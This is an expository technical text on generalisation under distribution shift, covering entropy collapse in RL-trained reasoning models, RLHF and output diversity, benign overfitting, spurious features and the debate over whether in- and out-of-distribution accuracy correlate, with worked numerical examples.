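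Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a general version for a simplified model in which training can adjust each option separately:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a))

Here π(a) is the current probability of option a, η is the size of the training step, and the advantage A(a) is the option's reward minus the average reward. Entropy falls when the options that are already more probable also tend to earn higher rewards. This was usually the case during the training of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the covariance stayed positive throughout.

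They also trained 11 models of between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without trying to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. A simple formula fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, accuracy would be about 34% at an entropy of 0.6, and its maximum would be 50%, at zero entropy. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

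On this account, the model gains accuracy by losing variation, and it stops improving when little variation is left. Some of the lost variation may be useful. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy in rare solutions, when models corrected their own errors, and at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however".

Cui and colleagues tried to slow the loss by limiting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the reinforcement-learning library verl, the better of their two methods raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 45.8% to 52.2%. Its score on AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems, rose from 21.8% to 36.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only 2 points on average.

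### Tests and corrections from 2026

Later work supports this explanation of why entropy falls. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found that in GRPO, a widely used training method, updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared six training objectives at two model sizes. In 95.5% of the cases where training had not failed, a covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between successive checkpoints.

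The link between entropy and accuracy held up less well in the same comparison, where entropy did not give a stable ranking of the models' accuracy. Cui and colleagues had warned that their formula might not be universal, since researchers using other models or training data had seen different patterns.

Part of the difficulty is that a model can vary its wording without varying its approach. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a case in which entropy over strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while entropy over tokens rose from 6.85 to 7.27. Anyone who looked only at the tokens would have concluded that the model was becoming more varied. The paper's theoretical model gives

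R = b − a exp(H/κ)

where H is now the entropy over strategies and κ is a further constant. When κ is 1, this has the same form as Cui and colleagues' formula.

Reinforcement learning usually narrows the range of a model's outputs, though rewarding a rare answer can raise entropy for a while. This narrowing also occurs outside mathematics. *ENVS* (2026) compared computer-use agents in 54 situations held out from training. The agent trained with reinforcement learning chose from a narrower range of actions than the original model, while another agent, trained with supervised learning on the results of a search, chose from a wider range. Supervised training moves a model's entropy towards that of its examples, so varied examples can make its outputs more varied.

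### Less varied answers, better generalisation

Low entropy may limit what further training can achieve, but it doesn't necessarily make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested both output diversity and performance on unfamiliar inputs. It compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which it learns to produce answers that score highly on a model of human preferences.

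One task was summarisation. They trained LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then tested it on other Reddit posts and on news articles. The second task was following instructions. The test inputs included instructions generated in the same way as the training set, instructions from other sources, and instructions with several steps each. GPT-4 judged whether the model's answer was better than a reference answer.

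To measure diversity, they took 500 inputs and sampled 16 answers to each. They compared the answers' wording and meaning, and checked how often their sentences contradicted or implied one another. They also measured how varied the answers were across inputs, using one answer per input.

The RLHF models performed better than the supervised ones on both familiar and shifted inputs, and their advantage grew with the size of the shift. Their answers to a given input were also much less varied, so less varied outputs do not always mean worse performance after a shift.

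The explanation may be that diversity fell more among outputs for the same input than across different inputs. Kirk and colleagues found a large loss of diversity among summaries of the same article. Across summaries of different articles they found a smaller loss, and only on some measures, which they interpreted as a tendency towards a particular style. A model that writes 16 similar summaries of one article may have found a good summary, but if it wrote similar summaries of 16 different articles, it would be ignoring its input.

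The narrower outputs of the RLHF models may not have caused their better generalisation in this experiment, because RLHF and supervised fine-tuning also differ in their training data and objectives. The evidence that RLHF models did better after the shift is also stronger than the evidence that their performance dropped less, and direct comparisons between the models gave a less clear picture than the absolute scores.

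It is also an early experiment on a small model, and later work has mostly addressed narrower questions. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training affect the diversity of next-token predictions and the diversity of finished texts differently. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved a bound on the generalisation error of RLHF that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times the data would halve the bound. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that adequately cover the relevant features. A severe shift could break the coverage assumption.

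The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that preference training may also damage calibration. A model can then give better answers while its probabilities predict less accurately how often it is right.

### Adding variation to the inputs

Engineers can also add variation on purpose. In data augmentation, they train on altered copies of each example, such as cropped, mirrored or recoloured photographs, and keep the original label. This works only if the alteration doesn't change the correct label. Mirroring, for example, is suitable for photographs of cats but not for images of letters, because it turns a "b" into a "d".

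Data augmentation trains a network on varied versions of its inputs so that its response changes less when inputs vary in those ways. After training on images of cats facing left and right, the network should respond to both in the same way. Whether this helps after a distribution shift depends on whether the engineer varied the features that the shift changes.

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to simulators. If the game engine behind the roadside detector's training images had given each roadside a random texture, texture would have been useless as a clue.

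In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, using only simulated pictures. They randomised the textures, lighting, camera position and surrounding objects in each picture, without trying to make the scene look realistic. On real images, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. A robot arm using the network picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts, some of them on cluttered tables.

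The randomisation did not remove the gap between simulation and reality, since errors on simulated images were only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, smaller than on real images. It also had to be extensive, because performance deteriorated when the 10,000 training images contained fewer than about 1,000 different textures.

Training a network on one kind of variation may not make it robust even to a similar kind. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted images. The networks outperformed people on the distortions from training but did very badly on others. Training with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make them robust to uniform noise, which changes the brightness of each pixel by a random amount.

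Similarly, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural shifts, such as a newly collected set of photographs. The main exception among the methods they tested was training on larger and more diverse datasets, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap in place.

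## Fitting the training sample exactly

Large networks often reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict well on new data from the same source, even though such a close fit would normally suggest severe overfitting. Whether they also predict well after a distribution shift depends on how they fit the noise and on what the shift changes.

### Bias, variance and noise

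Suppose the answer to an input x is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true relation and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Training on one sample produces a model f̂(x), and training on another would produce a slightly different one. If m(x) is the average prediction over all possible samples, the error on a new example is

y − f̂(x) = [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − f̂(x)] + ε

Now square both sides and average over training samples and noise. The cross terms vanish, because m(x) − f̂(x) and ε both average zero and are independent of each other. This leaves

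E[(y − f̂(x))²] = [f(x) − m(x)]² + E[(f̂(x) − m(x))²] + σ²

A model's expected squared error is the sum of its squared bias, the variance of its estimates across training samples, and noise that no model can remove. A model that is too simple for its task has high bias. An overfitted model has high variance because it fits the noise in its own training sample.

A regulariser is a penalty that discourages this. Ridge regression, a common example, penalises large weights. With one input x and one weight b, it minimises

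(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − b xᵢ)² + λb²

where N is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the true relation is y = 2x + ε, the noise has a variance of 4, and there are four training examples whose inputs have a mean square of 1. Without a penalty, the estimates of b average 2 and have a variance of 4/4 = 1. The penalty divides every estimate by 1 + λ.

| λ | Average estimate of b | Squared bias | Variance of estimates | Error at x = 1, without the noise |
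|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The mild penalty makes the estimates wrong on average but lowers the total error, because they vary less from one sample to another. The strong penalty biases the estimates too much.

### How an exact fit can still predict well

As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, then rises as the model approaches the size at which it can just fit every training example. Beyond that size, the error can fall again, a pattern known as double descent. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) calculates this curve for a simple kind of network and finds that the peak comes from the variance of the estimates.

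A straight line through two points shows why the peak occurs. Suppose the true value is 0 everywhere, but noise makes the training values +0.5 at x = 1 and −0.5 at x = 1.1. Only one line fits both points, and it falls to −9.5 at x = 2. A model with more parameters than examples has many exact fits, and most of them are less extreme. Gradient-based training tends to find the ones with the smallest weights, as *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) explains.

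Small weights can make the fitted noise almost harmless. Suppose a linear model has 100 training examples and 10 strong features with typical values of about 1. It also has 10,000 weak features, each randomly +0.01 or −0.01 and unrelated to the answer. One training label is too high by 1. The model can fit this error by giving each weak feature a weight of ±0.01, matching the feature's sign in that example. The 10,000 contributions of 0.0001 add up to exactly 1.

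In a new example, about half of the signs will disagree, so the contributions will mostly cancel and leave a typical error of only 0.01. If all 100 labels contain errors of about 1, the mean squared error will be about 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. The model has fitted every wrong label, but the weak features barely affect its predictions for new examples, a result called benign overfitting.

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, restate the conditions for it, which Bartlett and colleagues had worked out. There must be few strong directions in the input compared with the number of training examples n, and many weak ones. The total variance of the inputs must also be small compared with n times their variance in the strongest direction. The effective number of weak directions is

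R = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

where vᵢ is the variance of the inputs along weak direction i. If all the weak directions vary equally, R is simply their number. If one dominates, R is close to 1, and there is nowhere to spread the noise.

Theorists are still working out how general this is. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can give very different results when the model minimises the sum of the absolute values of its weights instead of the sum of their squares. For the usual squared version, *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) finds that adding a few directions with enormous variance does little damage, and that the variance of the estimates changes only in proportion to the number of directions added.

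### When a shift brings the noise back

In the example, the wrong labels do little harm only because the weak features stay small. Suppose these features take values of ±0.1 instead of ±0.01 after a shift. This is a covariate shift, since the weak features still have nothing to do with the answer. Each weak feature's contribution to the prediction is ten times as large, so the mean squared error from the fitted noise rises from 0.01 to 1, the size of the original label noise. Testing on a fresh sample from the old source would not have revealed this problem.

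Mallinar and colleagues derive a general version. Let k be the number of strong directions, and suppose that the shift multiplies the variance of the inputs by α in the strong directions and by β in the weak ones. For each unit of label noise, the variance of the estimates is roughly

before the shift: k/n + n/R

after the shift: α(k/n) + β(n/R)

In the example, it rises from 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 to 0.1 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.1. A shift that reduces both kinds of variation helps the model, and one that increases both harms it. If one rises and the other falls, the result depends on the number of weak directions. The table compares 200 weak directions with 10,000, with the same 100 examples and 10 strong directions.

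| Change in the variance of the inputs | Error with 200 weak directions | Error with 10,000 weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Strong directions doubled, weak cut to a tenth | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Strong directions cut to a tenth, weak doubled | 1.01 | 0.03 |

The formulas hold only up to constant factors, so whether each change is an increase or a decrease matters more than its size. With 200 weak directions, most of the error comes from fitted noise, and the model does better when the weak directions vary less. With 10,000, the noise is spread so thinly that the strong directions determine the error. Adding weak directions therefore makes the model more robust to extra variation in those directions, but not in the strong ones.

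Mallinar and colleagues tested this on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with linear models that fitted every label. Blurring the test images reduced their variation in the weak directions, and the models did better on them than on clean images. Adding noise increased that variation, and the models did worse. When the test images were both noisy and blurred, models trained on 500 images still did better on them than on clean images, but the added noise hurt models trained on 2,000 images. A larger training set can have this effect because the model must fit more wrong labels without having more weak directions to spread them over.

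This probably applies only in part to ordinary neural networks. Mallinar and colleagues trained small networks on 200 examples. With 2,000 input dimensions, the networks behaved as the theory predicted. With 20, both the "helpful" and the "harmful" shift worsened their performance, and the harmful one worsened it more. Making the networks wider did not change this. Most practical networks have many more parameters than training examples but fewer input dimensions than examples, so having many parameters does not guarantee that overfitting will be benign.

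### Larger models under covariate shift

Tripuraneni and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about large models. They studied random-feature regression, in which inputs pass through a layer of fixed random weights and training adjusts only the final layer. Model size is the number of random features. The inputs are Gaussian, the true relation is linear with added noise, and the shift changes only how the inputs vary.

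They call a shift hard if it moves variation from directions that were prominent in training to directions that were not. In ordinary linear regression with more examples than features, the error is proportional to the average of

(variance in use) / (variance in training)

over the directions. Take two features with training variances of 4 and 1. Without a shift, the average is 1. If the variances swap, it becomes (1/4 + 4/1)/2 = 2.125, so the error more than doubles although the total variation is the same. The model learned little about the quiet feature, and now that feature matters most.

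Once a random-feature model is large enough to fit its training data exactly, making it larger never increases its error after such a shift, provided the overall scale of the inputs stays the same. The gap between its errors before and after the shift never grows either. Tripuraneni and colleagues also proved that, as models of this kind grow, the error after the shift is a linear function of the error before it, which could explain the trend that Taori and colleagues observed among image classifiers.

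Model size also affects how well a regularisation penalty carries over to a new distribution. Engineers usually tune the penalty on held-out data from the training distribution. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that, for small models facing hard shifts, the best penalty after the shift was much stronger than the one chosen this way. In the limit of very large models, the two were the same. Over-optimising the penalty for the training conditions is therefore mainly a danger for smaller models, at least in this setting.

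Another argument for size concerns small changes to individual inputs. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, define a classifier's stability S as the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. They prove that if a classifier fits noisy labels much better than the true pattern allows, its stability is at most of the order of

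S ≈ √(p / (n d))

where p is the number of parameters, n the number of examples and d the number of input dimensions. A classifier with about as many parameters as examples must then be unstable when d is large. High stability requires p to be of the order of n × d. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 150 million parameters, though the theorem leaves the constant open and the effective dimension of real images may be much lower.

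Among networks that classified at least 99% of the training images correctly, wider ones were indeed more stable, until the effect levelled off. However, the theorem shows only that size is necessary for stability, so a large model can still be unstable. It also assumes that the inputs are spread out regularly, as in a Gaussian distribution. Von Berg and colleagues give no explicit bound on out-of-distribution error. A classifier that recognises birds by their background could be stable under small pixel changes and still fail when the background changes.

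### Minority groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of failure in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most of the waterbirds appear over water and most of the landbirds over land, which makes the background a spurious feature. The other, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, in which blond hair is much rarer among men than among women. They weighted the training examples so that every group counted equally, and measured the error on the group that fared worst.

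On both datasets, larger models had a lower average error but a higher worst-group error. On CelebA, the worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and more than 60% for networks large enough to fit every training example. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models that fitted every training example.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many examples a model has to memorise. Suppose 950 of 1,000 bird photographs have the usual background and 50 do not. A model that relies on the background has to memorise the 50 exceptions, while one that relies on the bird's shape has to memorise every photograph in which the shape is unclear, say 100. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, so training that favours small weights will favour the background. A small model can't memorise the 50 exceptions, and because they count for more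 in the loss, it has to learn the shape.

In a large linear model, giving rare examples extra weight has no effect on the final classifier, since the model can fit the exceptions anyway. Deleting common examples works better. With 50 usual and 50 unusual photographs, a model that relies on the background must memorise 50 of them, compared with about 10 if it relies on the shape. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced CelebA this way, they kept only 3.4% of the data, yet a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the best small model trained on all the data.

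They also ran simulations that let them change one thing at a time. With 90% of the examples in the majority groups, large models misclassified about 55% of the worst group, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When they balanced the groups or replaced the spurious feature with noise, large models did best. Increasing model size hurt only when the spurious feature was informative and there were too few counterexamples.

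Sagawa and colleagues' proof covers one particular exact fit, the one that keeps training examples as far as possible from the boundary between classes. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, ask whether a better training method could find a safer one. In their setting, a linear classifier learns from two sources, such as two hospitals. A core feature predicts the answer equally well everywhere, and a spurious feature predicts it with a strength θ that differs between sources and can be negative. The classifier's error is

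error(θ) = Q((c + θs) / (σ‖w‖))

where c and s measure its reliance on the core and spurious features, σ is the noise in the inputs, ‖w‖ is the overall size of its weights, and Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If c is 1 and s is 1.25, the classifier does well at θ = 1, but at θ = −0.8 the two contributions cancel and it is right only half the time.

Wald and colleagues prove that in some settings, every training method that fits all the examples with even a small margin almost certainly produces a classifier with a worst-case error of at least 50%. In the same settings, a two-stage method that does not require an exact fit gets the worst-case error as low as desired. A classifier that fits the training data exactly and ignores the spurious feature exists, but the inputs have so many more dimensions than there are examples that no method can reliably distinguish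 it from the other exact fits.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because each study assumes a different shift.

| Study | What the training data contain | What changes in use | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | Gaussian inputs and one linear relation | How much the inputs vary in each direction | Larger models have lower error and a smaller gap |
| von Berg and colleagues | Noisy labels and regularly spread inputs | Small changes to single inputs | A stable exact fit needs many parameters |
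| Sagawa and colleagues | A spurious feature with few counterexamples | The minority group becomes common | Larger models do worse, unless the groups are balanced |
| Wald and colleagues | Two sources and very many input dimensions | The spurious feature weakens or reverses | Exact fits can fail where a looser fit succeeds |

Tripuraneni and colleagues' data have no feature that predicts the answer in training and stops doing so later. This is the main reason a larger model can only help there. Their result is a poor guide to tasks where such a feature is likely.

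### When the relation between input and answer changes

The reversal of a spurious feature is a concept shift. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025) analyse such shifts in ridge regression in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*. They set the penalty to the best value for the training distribution. This removes the double-descent peak, so any remaining harm does not come from poor regularisation.

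Let the true weights be β in training and β̃ after the shift. Two numbers describe the change: κ is the length of β̃ divided by the length of β, and θ, now an angle, is the angle between them. With no training data, ridge regression predicts zero for everything. With unlimited data, it learns β exactly. If all the features are independent and vary equally, the errors after the shift are

no data: κ²‖β‖²

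unlimited data: (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)‖β‖²

Unlimited data gives a lower error than no data only if κ cos θ is greater than 1/2. The shift is then weak, and more training data always helps. If κ cos θ is less than 1/2, the shift is strong and every additional example makes the model worse. For example, if every weight shrinks to a quarter of its old value, the error rises from 0.0625‖β‖² with no data to 0.5625‖β‖² with unlimited data. If some features keep their effect and the rest lose it entirely, more data helps only when the features that keep it account for more than half of ‖β‖².

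The boundary is less sharp when some features vary more than others, because a model needs more data to learn the effects of the less variable ones. If a strong shift affects only the less variable features, error falls as the training set grows, then rises once the model has learned the effects those features had before the shift. If the shift affects only the more variable features, error is highest at an intermediate amount of data.

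Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained one to infer a linear relation from examples in its prompt, then changed the relation for the final question. Giving the model more examples improved its answers when the change was small and worsened them when the change was large.

Fitting the training data less closely, by using a stronger penalty, helps when the old relation weakens but not when it strengthens. In the earlier ridge example, if the true slope falls from 2 to 1, the error at x = 1 is 2.00 without a penalty, 1.00 with λ = 0.25 and 0.25 with λ = 1. If the slope rises to 3 instead, the errors are 2.00, 2.60 and 4.25.

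Overfitting in the strict sense reduces robustness mainly in two cases. In the first, a covariate shift amplifies the input directions in which the model fitted noise. Extra weak directions in the input protect against this. In the second, the model memorises a few counterexamples, which lets it keep relying on a spurious feature. Balanced groups or a looser fit protect against this. A strong concept shift harms even a model that has not overfitted, because the relation it correctly learned no longer holds.

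## Features that hold only in the training distribution

A model can make the best possible use of its training data, without overfitting, and still depend too heavily on the conditions in which the data were collected. Suppose a classifier uses two features of a photograph, the animal's shape and the background, to distinguish between two equally common animals. The shape indicates the correct animal 75% of the time, wherever the photograph comes from. The background does so 95% of the time in the training data, because photographers mostly found each animal in its usual habitat. The two features are independent given the label, so among photographs of the same animal, a misleading background is equally common whether or not the shape is misleading.

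The classifier has to choose between the features only when they disagree, which can happen in two ways:

background right, shape wrong: 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2375

shape right, background wrong: 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375

The background predicts the correct label in 86% of these disagreements, so the best rule is to always follow it, which gives 95% accuracy. Unlimited training data would lead to the same rule, and its accuracy on a fresh test set from the same source would also be about 95%.

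Now suppose someone uses the classifier on zoo photographs, where the background indicates the right answer only 40% of the time. Accuracy falls from 95% to 40%, which is worse than tossing a coin. A classifier that relied on shape would have scored 75% on both sets of photographs. The background is a spurious feature, and the change in its relationship to the label is a concept shift.

The photographs with misleading backgrounds make up 5% of the training data, and a filter for anomalies might well delete them. The background would then predict the label correctly in every remaining photograph. Keeping them doesn't help, because the most accurate rule on the full data gets every one of them wrong. To make shape the better predictor, an engineer would have to know in advance that the background will fail and give each of these photographs more than 6.3 times the weight of the others, which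 would bring the background's weighted accuracy below 75%.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on the ink surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image did not show, so using the ink made the network more accurate on its training distribution. In use, the network would see lesions before anyone had marked them.

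### Equal test scores, different models

In the animal example, every well-trained classifier fails in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues argue that many failures differ from this one because the training data do not determine which feature the model should use.

Suppose that the shape is also right 95% of the time. A classifier that follows the shape and one that follows the background then have the same training and test accuracy. At the zoo, the shape classifier still scores 95%, but the background classifier scores 40%. Which one the engineer gets may depend on the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

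D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They retrain a model, changing only something arbitrary such as the seed, and check that the test score stays the same. Then they run stress tests, such as measuring accuracy on particular groups of patients or on images from a different instrument. In every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they found models that differed from one another under stress. If the cause were a spurious feature that improved training accuracy, the models should all have the same weakness.

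Such differences can be large on Camelyon17, a dataset of breast tissue images. The task is to detect whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training images and uses different staining and imaging. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained networks of many designs on this dataset, with several seeds each. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on tissue from the new one. The spread remained when they averaged each design over ten runs, so the seed was not the only cause. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it.

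"Over-optimised" is a poor description of these models. Optimising less would not have shown the engineer which of them to choose, and one of the robust models scored as well as the rest on familiar hospitals. In the original animal example, by contrast, robustness lowers accuracy on the training distribution by 20 points. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that engineers can often constrain a model to use credible features without lowering its test score.

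### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues mainly found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy, and that the relation was very precise. The Camelyon17 dataset was an exception to this pattern.

Existing theory gave little reason to expect this. It supplied bounds of the form

|acc₁ − acc₂| ≤ d

where acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies before and after the shift, and d is a distance between the two distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In the animal example it is 0.55. The classifier that follows the background loses exactly 55 points and the one that follows the shape loses none, and the bound permits both.

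Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and random forests to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy before the shift against its accuracy after it. They used R² to measure how well a straight line fitted the points. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the line explains none of the variation.

| Training data | Test data after the shift | Models | R² |
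|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (networks pretrained on ImageNet) | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
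| Wildlife photographs (networks trained from scratch) | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues pass each accuracy through the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. The trend then has the form

β(acc₁) = Φ(a Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + b)

where a and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 80% accuracy before the shift should have 63.4% after it, and a model with 95% should have 87.4%. A model that actually goes from 95% to 90% lies above the trend, with an effective robustness of 2.6 points.

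The most telling result on whether optimisation makes models fragile comes from Miller and colleagues, who varied the training itself. They tested CIFAR-10 networks after every pass through the data, changed the regularisation and model size, and cut the training set to as little as 1% of its original size. All of these changes moved models along the same line relating accuracy on the original and shifted test sets, with an R² of 0.99. Training for longer improved the networks' accuracy on both test sets. The same held for the satellite images and several other shifts.

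A model on the line may still lose a great deal of accuracy, since the line can lie far below the one where the two accuracies are equal. Besides Camelyon17, the linear trend weakened on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, and on the wildlife photographs when they were divided differently into training and test data. Miller and colleagues partly explain this with a simple Gaussian model of the data, in which the correlation depends on how the shift changes the covariance of the inputs. The model correctly predicts that Gaussian noise weakens the correlation.

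Models pretrained on a larger dataset sometimes followed a different linear trend from other models. ImageNet-pretrained networks did so on the wildlife photographs, but not on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images.

### Four patterns in 31,000 networks

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tested how general the trend is. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 copies of networks already trained on ImageNet, using nine designs and 36 datasets. This gave them 172 pairs of familiar and shifted test sets.

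Accuracy on shifted data rose linearly with accuracy on familiar data in only some of the dataset pairs. In others, such as Camelyon17, networks with nearly identical accuracy on familiar data differed widely on shifted data. Some shifts were so severe that every network did badly, and some pairs showed no clear relationship between the two accuracies. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images was little help in predicting accuracy on shifted data, because it mostly tracked accuracy on clean images.

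However, Wenzel and colleagues never found that better accuracy on familiar data systematically went with worse accuracy on shifted data. Among the measures available from a single dataset, ordinary accuracy was also the best predictor of accuracy after the shift. They concluded that maximising ordinary accuracy was still a good strategy. If that is right in general, the failure in the animal example is possible but rare in practice.

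### The models that selection leaves out

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, replied that falling lines do occur, and that earlier studies had missed them because of the models they chose to plot. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.)

One experiment on the Camelyon17 hospital dataset used ten copies of one network design, trained from different seeds. In each copy, every layer except the last was frozen, and the last was retrained for one to ten passes through the data. For almost every copy, the versions that were more accurate on hospitals in the training data were less accurate on a new hospital. The differences on the training hospitals were small, though, and in some cases the pattern was visible only in enlarged plots.

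To get a wider range of models, Teney and colleagues then trained 24 last layers side by side with an extra penalty:

L = L_class + λ × L_diversity

The diversity term is high when two of the layers are sensitive to the same directions in the image features, so minimising it pushes the layers to use different directions. With these models included, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the familiar hospitals and then clearly fell.

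When Teney and colleagues instead kept only the ordinary models that had trained for ten passes, and plotted all ten copies together, the falling lines disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The same thing happens if a researcher saves only the version of each model with the highest in-distribution accuracy, because this discards any version that lost a little of that accuracy but gained more after the shift.

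A simple linear model from the same paper shows how accuracy can rise and then fall. The answer y depends on an invariant feature x and some noise, and the spurious feature s is a noisy copy of the answer:

y = x + ε

s = y + αδ

Here ε and δ are independent noise with variance 1, and α is larger after the shift, so that s becomes a less reliable copy. If the model predicts (1 − b)x + bs, its expected squared error is

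(1 − b)² + α²b²

Let α be 0.5 in training and 3 after the shift.

| Weight b on the spurious feature | Error in training | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 5.80 |

A small weight on the spurious feature helps both before and after the shift, because even a poor copy of the answer carries some information. Training performance keeps improving until the weight reaches 0.8, but performance after the shift worsens once the weight passes 0.1. An engineer who compared models with these two weights on held-out training data would therefore choose 0.8 and discard the more robust model.

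Teney and colleagues used standard training methods on five further datasets and recorded every pass through the data. Four of the five showed inverse correlations to some extent. The trade-off was clear on Waterbirds and on WildTime-arXiv, a set of research papers from different years. Waterbirds is weak evidence about the real world because its backgrounds are artificial. WildTime-arXiv is better evidence because nobody designed how its papers changed over time.

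Teney and colleagues also found the pattern in other researchers' results, where it had often gone unmentioned. Three benchmarks that test whether one sentence follows from another showed an inverse correlation under severe shifts. Question-answering experiments in the same paper used milder shifts and showed a positive correlation.

### What would make each side right

Both kinds of line can appear in the animal example. Suppose that the background indicates the correct animal 60% of the time at the zoo, instead of 40%. A weak network that recognises the background in half of the photographs and guesses on the rest is 72.5% accurate in training and 55% accurate at the zoo. A strong network that always recognises it scores 95% and 60%. Among networks that rely on the background, higher accuracy in training goes with higher accuracy at the zoo, so a researcher who tested a thousand of them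 would find a clean rising line.

The classifier that follows the shape scores 75% both in training and at the zoo. It is 20 points worse than the strong network in training but 15 points better at the zoo, and it lies about 19 points above a straight line through the other two classifiers. If few models in the sample use shape, the line fits the sample very well but does not show that a more robust classifier exists.

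Miller and colleagues are therefore right when models differ mainly in how well they detect the same features, and those features still beat guessing after the shift. When the background is right only 40% of the time, it is worse than guessing, so the strong network scores 40% at the zoo while the weak one scores 45%, and the line slopes down even if no model uses shape. Teney and colleagues are right when a feature that improves training accuracy becomes misleading or much noisier, and the models compared rely on it to different degrees.

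The complaint about selection applies more to Wenzel and colleagues, who chose four combinations of training settings in advance to include the best-performing models of each design, than to Miller and colleagues, who also plotted weak and partly trained models. Selection does not easily explain the rising line on newly collected photographs of the same ten kinds of object.

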